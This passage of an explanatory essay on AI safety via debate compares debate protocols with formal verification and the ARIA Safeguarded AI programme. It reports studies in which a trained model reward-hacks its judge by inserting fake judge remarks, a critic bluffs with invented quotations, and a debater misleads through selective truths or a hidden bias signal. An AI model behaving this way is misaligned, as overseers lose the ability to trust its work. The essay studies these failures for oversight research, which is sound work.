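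Without help, the judges were right 19.6 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.2 per cent with debate, 57.0 per cent when they read independent advice from the two models, and 62.1 per cent with collaboration. Since one of the two models was always right, choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50 per cent. Debate helped these judges only by reducing the choice to two answers, and their verdicts were less accurate when the models argued against each other than when the models gave independent advice.

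The result for collaboration is also less impressive than it looks. A judge who always sided with the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent. The judges also rarely overruled the models when they agreed. In the cases for which Jiang and colleagues give counts, the models reached agreement 607 times, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The judge nearly always accepted the agreed answer even when it was wrong.

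Debate did better with stronger judges. In a test with one of the model pairs, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost by about 3 points with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from a conflict that a weak one can't follow. They also assume that both models are sincerely looking for the truth, whereas debate is meant for cases where one of them may not be.

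Leibniz hoped that calculation would turn opponents into what he called conspirators in the truth, and the collaborative version of debate resembles that hope. But his disputants would have left a calculation that anyone could repeat, and a judge who learns only that two models now agree has no such calculation.

### Training with a critic

In these experiments, nobody had trained the models to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning, which could make the debates better or worse. Encouragingly, Khan and colleagues had found in 2024 that selecting the most persuasive of several possible arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

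Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

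Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem but did not give it to the judge or the two players. They used the answers to measure progress and to run a further comparison, in which a simple program set the reward by checking Alice's final answer against the correct one.

| What set Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution alone | 72.6% |
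| The judge, after also reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| A program that compared her answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

This table compares debate with a calculated verdict on the same task. Adding Bob closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between an unaided judge and the program, or about 45 per cent. Like Leibniz's comparison with van Ceulen's decimals, the program's check is possible only if somebody has already worked out the answer. It also accepts a right answer that Alice reached by bad reasoning.

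The larger benefit of debate appeared after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to please the judge instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. She began inserting fake remarks from the judge or Bob, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

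**The critic needed a word limit.** In early trials without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. If Bob always wins, Alice can't learn from the verdicts whether her solutions were correct, so training on them can't improve her mathematics. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without some such restriction, this kind of training probably normally produces debaters who learn to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

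Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest reviewer. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because objecting got him more reward. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice really had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, and these occasionally won him a few of the judge's votes.

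Bob struggled partly because of the judge. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when Kenton and colleagues trained him only to do that, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

Rebuttals made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but they helped in those by Kenton and colleagues when the judge was weak enough. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage.

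Kenton and colleagues tried a technique resembling Leibniz's advice, asking Alice, without a critic, to set out her solutions in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. Numbered steps in ordinary prose also lack the fixed rules of Leibniz's notation, so they could persuade the judge as any other text might.

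### A correct verdict and a fair picture

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 369 people, that presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Leibniz's notation would have protected a judge from this, since a reader checking a multiplication doesn't need to resist the author's style. Judges in a debate have to separate the argument from its presentation themselves.

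A different problem arises even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who argues that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Suppose the bridge has rusted bolts and beams that were too small from the start, and either fault alone makes it unsafe. The debater describes only the bolts. Everything the debater says is true, and the judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe. But the judge also comes away thinking that the maintenance crew is to blame, a question nobody debated.

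Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 cross-examination protocol, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation. Her reports can't be exact, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can use that tolerance to send a signal. She makes every report slightly too high if the crew was negligent and slightly too low if it wasn't. No single report is far enough off for Bob to challenge it successfully, but over many steps the pattern reveals whether the crew was negligent.

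The signal is very slow. With the protocol's most favourable settings, the theorem covers biases of up to 1 part in 2,400, and at that size Alice would need millions of steps to convey one yes-or-no fact reliably. The proof therefore matters mainly for enormous transcripts. The trick with the bridge takes only two sentences, because ordinary language gives a speaker far more choice about what to include. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a run of reports that lean the same way, even if each is acceptable on its own. This would make a steady bias riskier for Alice, but it would also give the judge more to check. The proposal applies to numerical reports, so it wouldn't make Alice mention the beams.

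Leibniz's notation wouldn't make her mention the beams either. Each sign would have only one meaning, so she couldn't shift the sense of "unsafe" partway through, but she could still choose which true statements to write down. Leibniz's 1680 plan for neutral reports made the writer responsible for including everything relevant. In a debate, that job falls to her opponent, Bob, but he is arguing that the bridge is safe, so he has no reason to bring up the beams.

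## How much of the judge's work can be put into a formal notation?

Long answers and invented quotations don't bias a proof assistant, so it would help to give such programs as much of the judge's work as possible. In the theory of debate, a program already runs the debate by fixed rules, and people only answer yes-or-no questions. Giving programs more of the work would require rules for answering those questions.

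### Why the theory treats people as black boxes

The program can use a person's answers but cannot see how the person reached them, which makes the person what complexity theorists call an oracle. Nobody can write down the rules by which people decide whether a reply is offensive or a contract is fair, but a theorem that holds for every possible oracle doesn't depend on those rules. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the aim of this approach to that of cryptography, where researchers want guarantees that they can prove from clear assumptions and that still fit real systems.

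This caution rules out the best-known way of checking a long computation with only one untrusted helper. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power questions a single prover, who may be lying, and makes random choices to catch the lies. Around 1990, theorists proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a prover can convince such a judge of any true claim in PSPACE without a second debater, and will almost never get a false one accepted.

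The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. Take the club that can meet only if the chair or the deputy comes and the secretary or the treasurer comes. Let a, b, c and d stand for these four people, with 1 for someone who comes and 0 for someone who stays away. "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which is 1 if either person comes and 0 if neither does. "And" becomes multiplication, so the expression

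(a + b − ab) × (c + d − cd)

is 1 when the club can meet and 0 when it can't. Of the 16 possible combinations of people, nine allow a meeting. A dishonest prover says that ten do.

1. The judge asks for the total as a straight-line formula in a, after adding up all the possibilities for b, c and d. The true formula is 3a + 3, which gives 3 if the chair stays away and 6 if the chair comes. The prover needs two values that add up to 10, so they offer a false formula, such as 4a + 3.
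2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 999 for a, say 50. The true formula gives 153 and the false one gives 203, so the prover now has to defend 203.
3. They do the same for b, c and d.
4. The judge puts all four random numbers into the original expression. If they are 50, 7, 20 and 3, the result is (−293) × (−37) = 10,841. The judge compares this with the value from the prover's last formula.

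The lie goes undetected only if a false formula agrees with the true one at the judge's random number. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 in each round, or 4 in 1,000 overall. With a hundred people instead of four, there would be 2^100 combinations but only a hundred rounds. Checking claims about games and other problems in PSPACE takes extra steps but uses the same method.

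In step 4, the judge has to know what happens when the chair counts as 50 and the deputy as 7. The judge can calculate the answer, even though it means nothing for a club. But suppose the club instead meets whenever its president thinks the meeting would be worthwhile. The president can give an opinion on each of the 16 real combinations, but not on a meeting with 50 chairs and 7 deputies, so the judge can't do step 4 and the method fails.

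### Results that survive an oracle

A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 that makes every interactive proof fail for some claims in the class coNP. These are claims that nothing of a certain kind exists, for example that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to one billion.

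A chatbot with a billion possible replies illustrates the difficulty. A prover claims that a human reviewer would find none of them offensive, but the reviewer would object to exactly one, and nothing about the others hints at which. A judge who asks the reviewer about a thousand replies has a one in a million chance of finding it. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because the prover can answer as if all the replies were harmless. If a second debater, Bob, can find the offensive reply and point to it, the judge needs to ask the reviewer only about that one.

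After this result, Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that some claims in coNP have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989, Fortnow and three colleagues used polynomials to prove that all of them do. An oracle result therefore shows which methods will fail, but a method that uses the details of the computation may still succeed.

Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that interactive proofs for coNP also fail with a random oracle, so Fortnow and Sipser's oracle was not an exception. But Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles, and people's opinions aren't random. These results limit protocols that ignore patterns in human judgement, and designers choose whether a protocol ignores them.

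Irving and Simon Marshall argued in a June 2025 post that, as a rule of thumb, an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues quote this rule. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE meets it, because the proof follows the statements and replies down to a final question and makes no assumption about how the judge answers it. The judge can't use polynomials, but the second debater makes up for that loss. Developers then have to train two well-matched debaters and hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

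### If the answers followed a formula

Fortnow also proved that IP = PSPACE still holds for an oracle with the right algebraic structure, meaning one that can answer consistently even when an input that is normally 0 or 1 is set to a number such as 50. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to AI oversight. In one of their protocols, a polynomial of fairly low degree gives all the oracle's answers.

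The prover draws one curve through all the questions in a computation and another through the answers, then commits to both using cryptography, which prevents changing them later. The judge picks a random point and asks the oracle a single question there. If any answer is false, the second curve is wrong almost everywhere, so the judge will almost certainly catch the prover with that one question. The guarantee holds only if the prover can't break the cryptography.

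This could work for a database, because a standard construction turns any table of yes-or-no entries into a suitable polynomial. To use it for a reviewer's opinions, somebody would first have to ask the reviewer about all billion replies and put the answers in a table.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected in 2018 that a neural network that predicts the reviewer's verdicts would judge most debates. Anyone can inspect such a network's code, so a prover could prove which verdict the network would give on a reply. But if the network approves a reply that would offend people, the proof will correctly show only that the network approves it. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice learned to exploit this sort of gap between a model's approval and the right answer.

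### How many questions a black box requires

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* quantifies the other drawback of the black box. If an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, any protocol needs at least about ρ^d questions to detect a flaw reliably.

The reason is simple when there is one level and the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims. If the judge asks about ten of them, there is some sub-claim the judge has at most a 10 in 99 chance of asking about, and the flaw could be there. When it takes several errors to overturn the conclusion, the same reasoning applies to groups of errors. With m questions, there is some damaging group for which the judge has at most an m/ρ chance of asking about any of its errors. Each further level divides that chance by ρ, so with d levels it is at most m/ρ^d.

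The judge needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions to be right 99 per cent of the time. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is 63 questions. The protocol in the same paper needs about 300, so a better protocol could reduce the number by a factor of five at most.

This limit is hard to get around because it holds even when the judge sees the whole argument in advance and gets help from an honest Bob. But it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it assumes that Bob can learn what the reviewer thinks only by asking. A real Bob would be a model trained on a lot of human writing, and could often guess which reply the reviewer would object to. The limit also requires that every question at the bottom of the argument be different, and that the judge can't infer anything about one answer from the others. In practice, a reviewer who objects to a joke in one reply will probably object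 to the same joke in another.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that theorists will have to relax the black-box assumption to make further progress. It considers the methods behind IP = PSPACE implausible for this purpose because they would essentially require someone to read the code of human judgement. Some weaker kind of knowledge about human judgement might be enough.

### A smaller version of Leibniz's demand

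Leibniz would have wanted to break the concept of offensiveness into simple parts, so that anyone could calculate whether a reply is offensive. Debaters could manage with much less formalization. Suppose the billion replies come from 10,000 templates, with only the customer's name and order number filled in, and reviewers always treat replies from the same template alike. Alice and Bob then have 10,000 questions to argue about instead of a billion, even though nobody has defined "offensive".

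This is a modest form of Leibniz's demand for a shared notation, since both debaters and the judge agree in advance that certain differences don't matter. People can adopt a notation by agreeing on it, as Europeans did with Arabic numerals, but a rule about reviewers also has to be true of the reviewers. If one template makes a pun that is harmless with most surnames and cruel with a few, the rule is false, and a dishonest Alice who knows this can use the rule to conceal the cruel cases.

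Institutions sometimes make such a rule true by imposing it. Once a law sets the speed limit at 50 kilometres an hour, a court no longer has to decide whether 70 was too fast for the road. The court's work becomes closer to calculation, but the court can no longer excuse someone who was driving safely on an empty road.

### Lean for the mathematics, debate for the rest

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a mixed design in which debaters formalise the mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate the rest. This would help with the arguments that debate handles worst, where a single false step invalidates the conclusion.

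For example, a hospital is considering a program that calculates drug doses and sends them to a bedside pump. Alice claims that the program is safe to release and gives seven sub-claims, all of which must be true.

| Sub-claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| 1. The program never uses memory that it has not reserved | Lean, using a formal definition of the programming language |
| 2. The program never sends a dose above 5 milligrams per kilogram of the patient's recorded weight | Lean |
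| 3. The compiled program does the same as the source code | Lean, using a formal model of the processor |
| 4. The rule in sub-claim 2 matches what doctors mean by an overdose | A pharmacist who approves the rule |
| 5. The mathematical model of the pump matches the real pump | Engineers who test the pump and approve the model |
| 6. A tired nurse will understand the warnings | Judgement, helped by trials with nurses |
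| 7. The benefits justify the remaining risks | Judgement |

Alice's argument has a sensitivity of 7 because she needs all seven sub-claims. Once Lean has checked the first three, only four could still be false, so the sensitivity falls to 4. If every sub-claim broke down in the same way for three levels, ρ³ would fall from 343 to 64.

The fourth sub-claim shows how debate and Lean could work together. For a patient who weighs 60 kilograms, the limit is 300 milligrams, and Lean confirms that the program never sends more than that at once. Bob then describes a nurse who thinks a request has failed and presses the button again. The program sends 280 milligrams at 9:00 and another 280 at 9:05. Each dose obeys the rule, but the patient has received 560 milligrams in five minutes. A pharmacist can see that the rule is wrong without reading code. Alice changes it to 5 milligrams per kilogram in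 any six hours, fixes the program, and gives Lean a new proof to check.

Debate suits this kind of sub-claim because one example can show that a formal rule is wrong, and the judge can understand the example without understanding the proof. But if Bob finds no such example, the rule may still be wrong in a way that neither he nor the pharmacist has thought of.

The list could also be incomplete. If someone records the same patient's weight in pounds, the program reads 132 as kilograms and sets the limit at 660 milligrams. All seven sub-claims could be true and the patient could still receive an overdose, because none of them is about whether the recorded weight is right. The debate protocols assume everyone has agreed on how to get from the sub-claims to the conclusion. For a question like this one, somebody has to judge whether the list covers everything that matters.

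### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a more ambitious attempt to use formal methods. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is running this research programme from 2024 to the end of 2027. Ammann sets out the programme's second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's work. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. It has shifted towards making society more resilient, for example through more secure software, and has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools.

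The approach requires three formal objects:

- **A model** describes how a system behaves, such as how a power grid responds to its controller.
- **A specification** describes which behaviour is acceptable. It could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.
- **A certificate** is evidence, which a small and trusted program can check, that the modelled system meets the specification.

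A certificate can be much easier to check than to find. For example, a model of a grid might imply that the controller at least halves any deviation from the correct frequency every second, as long as the deviation starts below 1 hertz. A checker that confirms this rule doesn't need to check each later moment separately. A deviation of 0.8 hertz will be at most 0.1 hertz after three seconds and will never grow. For a real grid, the shrinking quantity would be far more complicated, and the programme expects AI to do the hard work of finding it.

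ARIA also wants a common mathematical language in which people can express and combine the notations that engineers and scientists already use, from differential equations to circuit diagrams. This is closer to Leibniz's universal characteristic than anything in the debate literature, but it doesn't require finding the simple concepts behind all thought. Modellers choose the concepts for each system, so someone has to judge whether they chose well.

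Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools to help people write specifications and check them for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Another part concerns whose preferences a specification should reflect, and how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks or bargain over them. A regulator would also need some assurance that a proof applies to the version of the system a company has installed. The programme treats all of these as open problems.

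### Objections and replies

A common objection to formal verification is that a proof about a model doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. If the model has no storms in it, the controller's certificate gives no protection against a storm that brings down a power line. The programme would address this by building uncertainty into its models, including kinds that can't be expressed as a single probability. It would also monitor systems while they run and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. That is a reasonable answer for gradual changes, but an alarm during a storm is useful only if the grid has a safe state to fall back on.

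Many important kinds of harm have no formal definition. An engineer can specify that the frequency must stay within half a hertz of its target, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot manipulates its users. Chen and colleagues face a similar limit. Their protocols need an exact description of the computation that the AI should carry out, and they list tasks that nobody knows how to describe exactly as an open problem.

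Irving, then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more general case in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He does not expect "proofs of safety of any kind" for advanced AI. He thinks researchers will at best have theories with plausible assumptions, some theorems that follow from them, and experiments that test whether the assumptions seem to hold. He also expects that people will have to make judgement calls at every stage.

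Irving supports some uses of formal methods. He once set up a team at Google to work on translating ordinary language into formal proofs. He had turned to machine learning because he concluded that even mathematics needs common sense to choose between options. In the interview, he supports verification as a way to make software more secure, and hopes that companies working with Lean will shift some of their effort from mathematics to software. The Safeguarded AI programme has chosen cybersecurity as the initial focus for its applications, so it and Irving largely agree on this point.

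They differ more in how much they expect from formal methods beyond software. Ammann hopes that proofs will let people trust AI in work that now needs a human to check every step. Irving expects AI to become very good at the parts of a problem that people have formalised, but is unsure about the rest. It might be small enough for people to keep track of, it might confuse AI systems as much as it confuses people, or AI systems might learn to exploit it. In the hospital example, if proofs took less work, Alice could verify a new version of the program every hour, and the pharmacist would have to keep up with every change to the dose rule.
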